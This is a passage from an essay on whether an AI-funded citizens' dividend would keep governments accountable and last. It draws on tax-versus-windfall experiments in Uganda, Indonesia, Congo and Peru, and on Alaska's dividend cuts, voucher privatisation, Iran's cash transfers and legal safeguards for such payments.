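In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory of oil states to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people's education and health partly because they profit from people's work. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, that profit disappears, and whoever owns or taxes the AI has about as little financial reason to look after ordinary people as the ruler of an oil state. Drago and Laine think people can still prevent this, and propose guarding against AI disasters without concentrating control of the technology, favouring AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, and strengthening democratic institutions.

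*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose influence over governments and economies even if no ruler turns against the public and no AI rebels. Governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need staff and customers, for example, and a government that wants to crush a protest needs willing soldiers. Competition pushes each company and ministry to replace people with AI, one task at a time. A state with AI officials and AI police, funded by taxes on AI companies, could keep holding elections that decided less and less. People who lost income could also lose political influence, and the government would then be less likely to protect the income they had left.

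Some AI safety researchers reply that reliable AI systems could give people more control. Each citizen could have an AI assistant that reads budgets, notices broken promises and helps to organise campaigns. This would work only if the companies and governments running the assistants did not restrict how the assistants help users.

Elected politicians also need votes, whatever funds the budget. Most American pensioners no longer work and will never serve in the army, yet politicians are very wary of cutting their pensions. But pensioners have allies in workers, who expect to retire one day and so have their own reason to defend the system. If nobody worked, recipients of an AI payment would have no such allies. Pensioners' votes also protect them only as long as elections decide who governs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the influence of elections to weaken.

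### Whether people ask less about money they did not pay

Researchers can test one part of the theory in experiments, namely the claim that people demand less of their government when they have not paid for it. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, offers a psychological reason why this might be true, even of people who cannot refuse to pay. People usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and a tax starts them off with a loss. In a simplified form of her model, a citizen punishes a bad leader when

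β × (U_full − U_actual) > c

U_full is how she would feel if the leader spent the whole budget on the public, and U_actual is how she feels about what the leader actually spent. β is how much she cares about punishing bad leaders, and c is how much she loses by doing so.

Suppose that β is 1, c is 4, and losing one coin feels as bad as gaining two feels good. The budget is 5 coins per person, of which the leader spends 2 on the public and keeps 3. If the money came from oil, the citizen has gained 2 coins when she could have gained 5. The difference of 3 is less than c, so she does nothing. If the money came from her wages, she has lost 3 coins when she could have broken even. That loss feels like 6, which is more than c, so she acts.

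Martin tested this in Kampala, Uganda, with a game in which 296 people played citizens. In one version, the citizen earned 1,000 shillings and paid 500 in tax, which Martin's team doubled and gave to the leader as a "group fund". In the other, the citizen earned 500 shillings and the leader received 1,000 from outside. Either way, the citizen had 500 shillings and the leader had 1,000 when the leader decided how much to pass on. The citizen could then pay 100 shillings to make the leader lose 400. Partners were anonymous and changed every round, so the citizen gained nothing from punishing except satisfaction.

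On average, untaxed citizens punished leaders who passed on less than 408 shillings, while taxed citizens punished those who passed on less than 460, a threshold 13% higher. The increase was about 30% among the groups with the most experience of paying taxes. Martin sees a similar pattern in Ugandan politics. In 2012 nearly $20 million of foreign aid vanished from the prime minister's office without any reported protests. That year, market traders in the town of Lira, who paid fees to the council, dumped rubbish outside City Hall because nobody was collecting it. But uncollected rubbish is also much easier to notice than missing aid.

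Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, ran an experiment with 1,863 adults in Blora, an oil-rich district of Indonesia, shortly before a local election. Some paid a simulated tax to the district government and learned how much of its revenue came from taxes. Others paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls. The tax group was five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and six points more likely to use a postcard to tell the district head they were dissatisfied. They were no more willing to take part in politics in other ways.

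Paler also gave a random half of the participants information about how the district spent its money. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 percentage points, and the effect was about the same whether or not they had paid the tax. People in the windfall group were less inclined to look for such information, but no more tolerant of waste once they had it. If people react the same way to AI money, publishing a fund's accounts in a form that ordinary people read could do more for accountability than taxing citizens would.

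### A tax campaign in Congo

The most realistic experiment took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government began its first citywide property tax campaign in 2016. As Weigel reports in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, the government chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered the owners and asked for the money on the spot. The share who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

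People in the visited neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part was a real commitment, costing the average participant about as much as a household earned in a day. The effect showed no sign of fading, although it was measured on average eight months after the collectors' visit.

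In Kananga, people who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who did not. Participation was higher among people whom the collectors had registered but who had not paid. If taxes worked by making people feel a loss, as Martin suggests, those who paid should have been the most active. At the meetings, many residents offered to pay in return for better services, and one asked why people should pay while erosion threatened their neighbourhoods. Weigel concludes that bargaining best explains the results, though he also finds signs that the campaign made people think the government had more money and was better able to help them.

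Bargaining is also the explanation that should most worry people who receive an AI payment. Residents of Kananga could threaten not to pay, but people who pay no tax have nothing to withhold, and the government could threaten to stop their payments. A government could tax back part of the dividend to make people feel like taxpayers, but refusing to pay would give them no leverage. The Kananga campaign was also the first time officials had asked most residents for any tax, and the research centre ICTD notes that the effect might fade as people get used to tax collectors.

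### Equal demands for oil, aid and taxes

Other experiments found no difference between taxes and windfalls. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation*, asked large national samples in Ghana and Uganda to sign petitions and donate money to support scrutiny of government spending. They told some people that the money being spent came from taxes and others that it came from oil or foreign aid. Roughly half were willing to act in every case, and even wealthier, better educated and taxpaying participants were no more willing to act over taxes.

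The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests two reasons. Many taxes in these countries, such as value-added tax, are hidden in prices, so people hardly notice paying them. People may also feel strongly that oil and aid already belong to them. In experiments in Uganda, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found support for the first reason, as taxes hidden in prices gave players little sense that the budget was theirs.

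*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compares six experiments, and its results are consistent with this evidence. Taxes made people modestly more willing to punish leaders in the laboratory games but had no significant effect in the surveys. In the Ugandan survey experiment, people given information about oil or aid were no less active than people given none. The theory's assumption that people lose interest in public money they did not pay in is therefore probably wrong. That is encouraging for an AI dividend, although Ghanaians and Ugandans still expected to work for a living and did not depend on a payment from the state.

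### Telling people that the money is theirs

If people watch public money closely when they feel it is theirs, a government or a campaign group might be able to create that feeling without a tax. Psychologists call the feeling psychological ownership, and it doesn't depend on legal title. For example, a couple may own two cars jointly, but each may feel that only the one they drive is theirs.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, tested this with Martin's game, this time with 1,032 people in Kampala playing citizens. The leader's fund counted as 10 units, and each citizen said in advance the smallest amount she would accept without punishing the leader. In some sessions, she first heard that 5 of the 10 units were the share of the oil money "that belongs to you, as the citizen", though she never held those units and the rules of the game did not change. Other citizens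 heard only that oil money is meant to belong to all Ugandans. The researchers also tested the personal-share message with foreign aid.

| What people experienced or heard | Feeling that the money was theirs | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Game: they paid a tax | Rose | Demanded 0.42 units more |
| Game: half the oil money belongs to you | No clear rise | Demanded 0.44 units more |
| Game: half the aid money belongs to you | Rose | Demanded 0.40 units more |
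| Game: oil belongs to all Ugandans | Not a separate result | No change |
| National survey in Uganda: your household's share of aid | Rose by 0.31 SD | No clear change (0.04 SD) |
| National survey in Uganda: your household's share of oil | Rose by 0.33 SD | No clear change (0.02 SD) |

In the game, telling citizens about a personal share raised their demands about as much as taxing them did. The increases were between 7% and 10% of the 4 to 5 units that citizens typically demanded. The general statement about all Ugandans had no effect. If the same holds for AI wealth, a yearly statement of each person's share would do more than a slogan about common property, and Bruenig's plan to let citizens follow the value of their share online might also help.

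The national survey is the harder test because it involved real public money and real political acts. Interviewers told people how much oil or aid money the government had received over ten years and how much an equal split would have given their village and household. People then planned how they would have spent their household's share. Afterwards they could direct a small donation to an anti-corruption charity instead of a health charity, send a message to a national official, and pay for text messages about government spending.

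The personal figures did make people feel that the money was theirs, but among the 845 heads of household analysed, those who had heard the figures acted hardly more than those who had not. The estimates are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.2 SD, but equally consistent with no effect. De la Cuesta and colleagues write in their abstract that all the experiments, including this one, show that stronger feelings of ownership significantly increase pressure on leaders, but their results support that only indirectly.

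The researchers' claim relies partly on a correlation. People who felt one standard deviation more ownership scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the index of political acts, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Something the survey did not measure, such as an interest in politics, could explain both. De la Cuesta and colleagues also estimated that the message increased action by strengthening feelings of ownership, but that its other effects offset the gain. They suggest that hearing about huge sums that never arrived may have disheartened people. That is possible, but the analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both ownership and action.

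The message seemed to raise scores on the index by about 0.2 SD among people who doubted that they could influence politics. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. But the researchers had predicted a larger effect among people with more confidence in their influence, and those people became slightly less active, if anything. Because the effect appeared in the opposite group from the one predicted, it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

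### Mining money in Peru

Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, tried a similar idea in four Peruvian districts that receive a share of the taxes paid by mining companies. Conditions looked favourable because officials there have long presented this money as compensation to local people for minerals taken from their land, much as supporters of an AI dividend talk about royalties for shared knowledge.

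The researchers divided 1,950 people into six groups and described the local budget to most of them. The budget was always the same size, but some people heard that it came from local taxes and others that it came from mining. Some also heard a message that the money came from residents like them or compensated them for the mining. The compensation message did not significantly strengthen people's sense that the mining money was theirs. The tax message raised the sense of ownership slightly, by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and only among those who knew that they paid at least two kinds of tax. About 42% of the people who heard no message said they had paid no tax in the past year.

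None of the messages changed what people did. About two thirds of those who heard no message signed a request for the mayor to explain the budget at a public meeting, and the messages did not raise that share. Around 12% of all participants gave up a tenth of their participation payment to send the mayor a postcard, with no difference between groups. Alvarado and colleagues report that the tax message increased interest in monitoring the council by 0.17 SD, but they counted only people in that group who said afterwards that the money felt like theirs. These people may have been more interested in local politics to begin with, so the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

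The Peruvian message was a single general statement, more like the Ugandan survey's line about all Ugandans than its personal figures. A stronger message might have done more to make people feel that the mining money was theirs, but the Ugandan survey suggests that they might still not have acted on that feeling.

Among the 65 people in the two ownership groups who sent a postcard, those who had heard about taxes asked for more benefits for themselves or their own community, while those who had heard about mining money were more likely to ask for things that would help the whole district. The sample is very small, but the difference suggests that people who feel they have paid may want their own money back, and that money nobody paid in might be easier to spend on everyone.

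Politicians can also weaken people's sense of ownership. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil". In 2020 the American government printed President Trump's name on pandemic relief cheques, although Congress had authorised the money. A ruler who puts his name on AI dividend payments might persuade recipients that they owe him gratitude.

### Whether anyone in power would listen

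In the Ugandan games, punishment always worked, whatever the leader did, but outside the laboratory a petition or a postcard works only if an official cares about it. No experiment has changed how much a government needs its people, so none has tested whether a government that needs no workers or soldiers would still respond to demands. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) came a little closer in *On Revenues and Accountability* by questioning more than 500 members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda about different sources of revenue. But the politicians' answers can't show how they would treat people they no longer needed.

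Alvarado and colleagues summarise research on Latin American countries in which windfalls of outside money led to more corruption and patronage without improving public services, while extra tax revenue did improve them. Outside money may therefore change what officials do more than what citizens want, perhaps partly because people don't know how much money there is. In an earlier national survey in Peru, more than 60% of people could not say which of four broad ranges their local budget fell into. However, the officials in these cases still needed local people's votes, and the state as a whole still needed those people's work.

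Kuwait is closer to the case that Drago and Laine fear. Foreigners do most of the work, citizens pay no income tax, and the state supports them generously out of its oil revenue. Yet for decades Kuwaitis elected a parliament that questioned ministers and pressed for more spending on citizens. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis went on making demands without paying income tax, but the emir could close their parliament without risking the state's main source of revenue.

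One monarchy's experience can't show what would happen in an established democracy, where courts, rival parties and officials' own beliefs also restrain the government. Kuwait's government also still needed its citizens to some extent, since many of them work for the state. But if a government's response does depend on what citizens can withhold, they can press hardest for a good payment while their work still matters, because a strike can still shut down services such as trains.

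## Whether a claim can be cut, sold or eroded

Citizens who win a good payment while employers still need them will need to keep it for decades after that changes. Legislators can cut the payment, holders can sell their claim to it, or rising prices and incomes can erode it without any decision. Insecurity affects people's standing even when the payment is paid in full, because a person who knows that an official or a manager could take her income away has reason to be careful around them.

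### How Alaska's dividend lost its formula

For more than three decades Alaska's legislators paid the dividend that the formula prescribed. In May 2016, with oil revenue very low, they approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it in June, leaving $695.65 million. The legislators needed a three-quarters majority to override him, and they did not hold a vote. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

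State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment that created the fund let legislators commit its income to dividends through a standing law, leaving no yearly appropriation for a governor to veto. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the oil money that goes into the fund, but the court held that the exception does not cover the fund's income. The constitution therefore protects only the fund's principal, and the legislature must appropriate the dividend each year, subject to the governor's veto.

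The lawyer Jack McGee, who had represented three residents supporting the suit, thinks the judges were wrong. *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision* (McGee, 2020) argues that they gave the word "provided" a meaning that ordinary voters in 1976 would not have had in mind. The ruling stands, however, so legislators may ignore the formula even though it is still law.

They have ignored it every year since. The payments up to 2024 in the table come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The amounts the formula would have given come from Alaska Landmine's *Latest Permanent Fund projections show statutory PFD would consume over 80%* for 2021, Wielechowski's own figure in the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702* for 2024, and Fortune (2025) for 2025. The 2026 estimates range from the one in the governor's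 budget to the one in Keithley (2026), *PFD cuts leave money on the table*. Keithley campaigns for full dividends.

| Year | Paid per person | What the formula would have given | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | All |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About twice as much | About half |
| 2021 | $1,114 | About $3,500 | 32% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | About $3,500 | 49% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 | 26% |
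| 2026 | $1,200, including energy relief | $3,650 to $3,900 | 31–33% |

The best year for recipients was 2022, when they got $3,284, including $662 for energy costs. Even then the formula would probably have paid more than $4,000.

### What 600,000 recipients managed to protect

More than four in five Alaskans receive the dividend and so have a reason to defend it, but this has not protected its size. In 2026 the governor, Mike Dunleavy, asked for $2,366 million. The House approved $992 million, enough for $1,500 each, and the Senate reduced that to $674 million, which became law, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The House vote was 21 to 19, with every minority Republican against (KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)).

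Legislators say they cannot afford the formula. Since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, and they limit how much they draw each year. In 2021 a full dividend would have taken almost 82% of that draw. Senator Bert Stedman said in December 2025 that Dunleavy's approach would have left the state "completely broke" (KTOO's *Dunleavy’s proposed budget requires $1.5B from savings* (2025)). A larger dividend leaves less money for schools and roads, which most recipients also use, and Alaska has no income tax that could pay for both.

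Keithley calls the cuts a tax, and quotes the economist Matthew Berman calling them "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Whether or not they count as a tax, they hurt poor people most, because an equal dividend is a larger share of a low income. That is also why paying the dividend helps poor people most. By Keithley's figures, the 2026 shortfall was about $2,700 a person, or $10,800 for a family of four. That is 27% of income for a family on $40,000 and 2.7% for one on $400,000.

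Elections have not settled the matter. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising dividends set by the formula. His first budget proposed $3,000 dividends and deep spending cuts to help pay for them, and critics said he had not mentioned the cuts in the campaign (Alaska Public Media's *In new budget, Alaska Gov. Dunleavy proposes big PFDs and sharp reductions* (2019)). Opponents of the cuts began a petition to recall him, and the 2019 dividend came to $1,606.

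The dividend has survived, though. It has not fallen below $992 since the veto, and even Stedman does not want it to go below $1,000. In June 2026 Walker, running for governor again, proposed to abolish it in exchange for one last payment of $10,000 (Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). He did not reach the final four, and the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won in November (Bickerton (2026), in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). Because the primary had 17 candidates, Walker's defeat is only weak evidence that his proposal was unpopular.

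So a large constituency seems to have prevented the dividend from being abolished, but not from being cut. People who lived on such a payment would have more reason to fight cuts than Alaskans, most of whom have wages, and poorer American pensioners do defend Social Security hard. But a cut of two thirds would also do far more harm to people who lived on the payment.

### Selling the claim for cash

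Walker's proposal amounted to a sale. According to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Walker’s $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*, he planned to ask the next year's dividend applicants whether they wanted the $10,000, and to send legislators a bill if most said yes. Alaskans not yet born would have had no say. A payment of $1,000 a year for ever is worth about $20,000 to someone who could earn 5% on savings, so even the reduced dividend was worth twice the offer. People who needed the cash, expected to leave Alaska or thought that legislators would keep cutting the dividend might still have accepted.

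Russians faced that choice individually after the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher in 1992. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles and cost 25 roubles, and nearly all of the 148 million people eligible collected one. Holders could exchange vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds or sell them to anyone for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

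Many people sold their vouchers quickly, on the street or to dealers. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, wages often came late, and few people could judge what a share in a factory was worth. Vouchers mostly traded for less than $20. At $10 each, all the vouchers in the country would have cost about $1.5 billion, so a few buyers with cash could buy a great deal of industry. Millions of others gave their vouchers to investment funds, many of which collapsed or disappeared.

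Employees did better at first, because most companies chose an option that let workers and managers buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply. But managers ran the shareholders' meetings and could threaten a worker's job, and over the next few years they bought many of the workers' shares. Some of the concentration that followed came from a scheme separate from the vouchers. In 1995 the government pledged its shares to banks in return for loans, which produced several of the largest oil and metals fortunes.

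The Czech scheme did not let people sell their vouchers. From 1992 any adult could buy a book of 1,000 points for 1,035 crowns, roughly a week's pay, and bid the points for shares in state companies. About six million Czechs took part in each of two rounds. Yet in the first round they entrusted some 70% of their points to investment funds, partly because the financier Viktor Kožený had promised customers of his Harvard funds, which had no link with the university, more than ten times their money back within a year.

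Many of the biggest funds belonged to banks that the state still partly owned. These banks also lent to the companies in the funds, so they had little reason to be strict with them. Some fund and company managers sold assets cheaply to firms they controlled. Czechs called this "tunnelling", which is now a standard term in finance. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence. Many Czechs therefore lost most of the value of their stake without ever deciding to sell it.

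Russia and the Czech Republic were creating stock markets and company law almost from nothing, and most of the shares paid little or nothing in the early years. People would probably be slower to sell a share like Colin's, which pays $1,800 a month. But the poorest holders would still be the most tempted to sell, and most who sold would sell to people who were already rich.

### Stakes that nobody can sell

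Growiec and colleagues would ban sales altogether, as would Roemer, whose plan would not let citizens sell their coupons for money. A similar ban has long applied in Alaska. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by giving about 80,000 people shares in new Native corporations and barring them from selling the shares for 20 years. As the ban's end approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress then extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and they have almost always kept it. Shareholders still elect the boards and receive dividends, so people can own something in a meaningful sense without being able to sell it.

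A ban on selling would limit what Colin could do with his stake. At a 5% return, an income of $21,600 a year corresponds to a stake of $432,000. If he could sell a tenth of it, he would have $43,200 to start a business or move to another city, and would give up $180 a month. If he cannot sell, he has only his monthly payment to spend. He can also borrow only against his income, because a bank will not accept a share as security if it could never take possession of it. Meade valued property because people could draw on it in a crisis, which Colin could not do. He might also reasonably resent a state that trusts shareholders to manage their own property but does not trust him to manage his.

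Lenders would look for ways around a ban on selling stakes. A company could offer Colin cash today in return for his next ten years of payouts, and he would still own his share but receive nothing from it during that time. American law already forbids people to sign away their future Social Security benefits, and the ban would need a similar rule.

Milder rules would restore some of the freedom. The fund could lend Colin two years of payouts, $43,200, and deduct the repayments from later ones, giving him capital without a buyer ever owning his share. Or holders could be allowed to sell up to a fixed part of their stake, and only back to the fund. Under either rule, some people could still end up with less than their neighbours, but nobody could lose their whole stake.

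A ban on selling also does not protect holders from bad managers, as the Czech case shows. Holders need a way to leave a fund they distrust, which Roemer's plan would give them. They also need auditors who do not depend on the managers for work.

### Iran's fixed payment

Rising prices alone can reduce the value of a payment as much as any veto. In December 2010 the Iranian government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long subsidised, and began paying nearly every resident 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) put the payment at more than a quarter of the median income per person. No other country had come so close to a basic income for the whole population.

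Iran's government kept the payment at 455,000 rials as prices rose. Sanctions cut the country's oil income, and the payments cost more than the higher energy prices brought in. The state borrowed to cover the difference, which added to inflation. Prices more than doubled within four years, and by early 2022 they were roughly ten times as high as in 2010, so the payment bought about a tenth of what it had at the start. The new energy prices were also fixed in rials, so inflation gradually brought back the subsidies that the payment was meant to replace. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for all but the richest households when it withdrew another subsidy.

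Iranians did value the money. In 2014 the government asked people who did not need it to give it up, and about 73 million applied to keep receiving it. Openly stopping the payment would have angered almost the whole country, whereas leaving the amount unchanged required no announcement or vote.

Alaska's dividend has lost value in the same way. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000, and so were the regular dividends of 2025 and 2026, when $1,000 bought less than a third as much.

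### What a payment should be tied to

An indexed payment rises by rule with some other figure. Social Security pensions, for example, rise each year with consumer prices, so inflation does not reduce what they can buy. In a fast-growing economy, though, keeping up with prices may not be enough. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed-sum basic income would soon become irrelevant, and suggest tying it to total output or to capital.

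Suppose average income is $120,000 per adult and doubles every ten years while prices stay the same. The government can pay every adult either a fixed $12,000 a year or an equal share of a quarter of the country's capital income. The two payments are equal at first, when capital receives 40% of all income. Capital's share then grows by ten percentage points a decade as machines replace workers.

| Year | Average income per adult | Fixed $12,000 as a share of it | A quarter of capital income, per adult | As a share of average income |
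|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120,000 | 10% | $12,000 | 10% |
| 10 | $240,000 | 5% | $30,000 | 12.5% |
| 20 | $480,000 | 2.5% | $72,000 | 15% |
| 30 | $960,000 | 1.25% | $168,000 | 17.5% |

Without inflation, someone on the fixed payment can still buy as much as she could at the start. But she is now very poor compared with everyone else and would struggle to pay for anything whose price rises with other people's incomes, such as a home in a popular city. If prices rose by 3% a year, her $12,000 would buy only what about $4,900 bought at the start. Even a payment that rose only with prices would soon fall short of the full share in society's way of life that Marshall wanted.

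In 1980 the British government linked the basic state pension to prices alone, ending the rule that it rose with average earnings when they grew faster. Payments kept their purchasing power, but over the next 30 years the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth, without any further change to the rules.

When a payment is linked to capital income, recipients share the losses as well as the gains. If profits in the example fell by 30%, the first year's payment would fall from $12,000 to $8,400. Alaska's formula worked this way before any governor interfered. The dividend fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012 because the fund had lost money in the financial crisis and the formula counted that year for five years. When the year dropped out of the calculation, the dividend rose from $900 in 2013 to $1,884 in 2014. Averaging softens the fall but keeps payments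 low long after markets have recovered. A government could instead guarantee a minimum that rises with prices and add the share of profits to it, with taxpayers or a reserve covering any shortfall in bad years.

Whether a payment keeps its value also depends on what it is linked to. If Growiec and colleagues are right that the lasting income goes to the owners of hardware, a payment funded only by a tax on AI tokens would shrink in relative terms. They point out that a share of capital needs no index, because it grows with the capital stock. But a capital stake can also erode if the companies in the fund lose their business to newer rivals or issue new shares to other investors. The Sanders bill guards against dilution by new shares.

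A government that wanted payments to grow with AI hardware could also sell permits to build robots and computing power, and share out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues attribute this idea to Larsen and others, and note that companies would find permits harder to avoid than a tax because they would have to pay before building anything.

### Who can still undo each protection

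Each model can have legal protection of a different kind, and different people could remove it.

| Protection | Model that it suits best | What it secures | Who could still undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rule | Equal dividend | A payment formula that ordinary laws cannot change | A large majority of legislators together with voters, or judges who read the rule narrowly |
| Independent trustees | Public fund | Sound investment, and the payout if the law puts them in charge of it | Whoever appoints the trustees, and the legislature |
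| Individual title | Stake in a person's own name | The asset itself | Legislators through taxes, managers through waste or fraud, and the holder by selling |
| Claim in court | Entitlement | Whatever the current law promises | The legislature, by changing the law |

Alaska has tried twice in recent years to put its dividend in the constitution. In April 2024 the House voted 22 to 18 for an amendment guaranteeing a yearly payment, five votes short of the two thirds it needed (Wrangell Sentinel's *Alaska House rejects proposal to put the PFD in state constitution* (2024)). The proposal came from a bipartisan group formed in 2021, after arguments over the dividend brought the state within a week of a government shutdown. In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed another amendment, which would put half of each year's draw from the fund toward dividends. The Peninsula Clarion's *Dunleavy writing constitutional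 checks he can’t cover* (2026) estimated the dividend at $3,300 a person in 2028 and objected to the cost.

The objection applies to any constitutional promise of money. A legislature that could not reduce the dividend in a bad year would have to cut services or raise taxes. This argument is stronger against guaranteeing a fixed sum than against guaranteeing a share, which falls when there is less to share out. Constitutional protection also covers only what the text specifies. Alaska's voters protected the fund's principal in 1976 and may have assumed that this protected the dividends too.

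Trustees can keep politicians from investing a fund badly, but they often have no power over what it pays out. Legislators still decide Alaska's dividend even though the fund has a board of trustees. A law could let trustees set the payout by a published rule, but the governor or president who appoints them could then choose people who share his views. In the United States, the Supreme Court has recently weakened the rules that stop presidents from dismissing independent officials. Recipients would also find it harder to influence trustees than legislators.

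Title in a person's own name gives more protection than either, because the American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. But a government can still press people to give up what they own. In 2010 the Hungarian government wanted the savings of about three million people who held private pension accounts alongside the state scheme. Rather than confiscate them, it announced that people who kept their accounts would lose their future rights to a state pension, and about 97% of members gave the state the money. A government could do much the same with AI shares by offering a generous payment only to those who gave them up.

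Courts protect entitlements very differently from country to country. In the United States, *Flemming v. Nestor* left Congress free to reduce pensions that workers had paid for. In Germany, the Constitutional Court has treated such pensions as property since 1980, although legislators may still adjust them for good reason. Latvia's Constitutional Court went further in December 2009, when it struck down pension cuts and ordered the state to repay the money. The government had cut pensions by 10%, and by 70% for most pensioners with jobs, to meet the terms of international loans.

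All four protections depend on the government obeying the law, as Latvia's did. A ruler who can suspend parts of the constitution, as Kuwait's emir did, can also ignore trustees, shareholders and judges. Under a government that obeys the law, a scheme is safer when no single group can undo all of it. For example, Colin could hold a share that he cannot sell, in his own name, in a fund managed by trustees, while the constitution guaranteed everyone a minimum income that rose with average incomes. Legislators could still tax his payouts, but they would need the voters' consent to lower the minimum.
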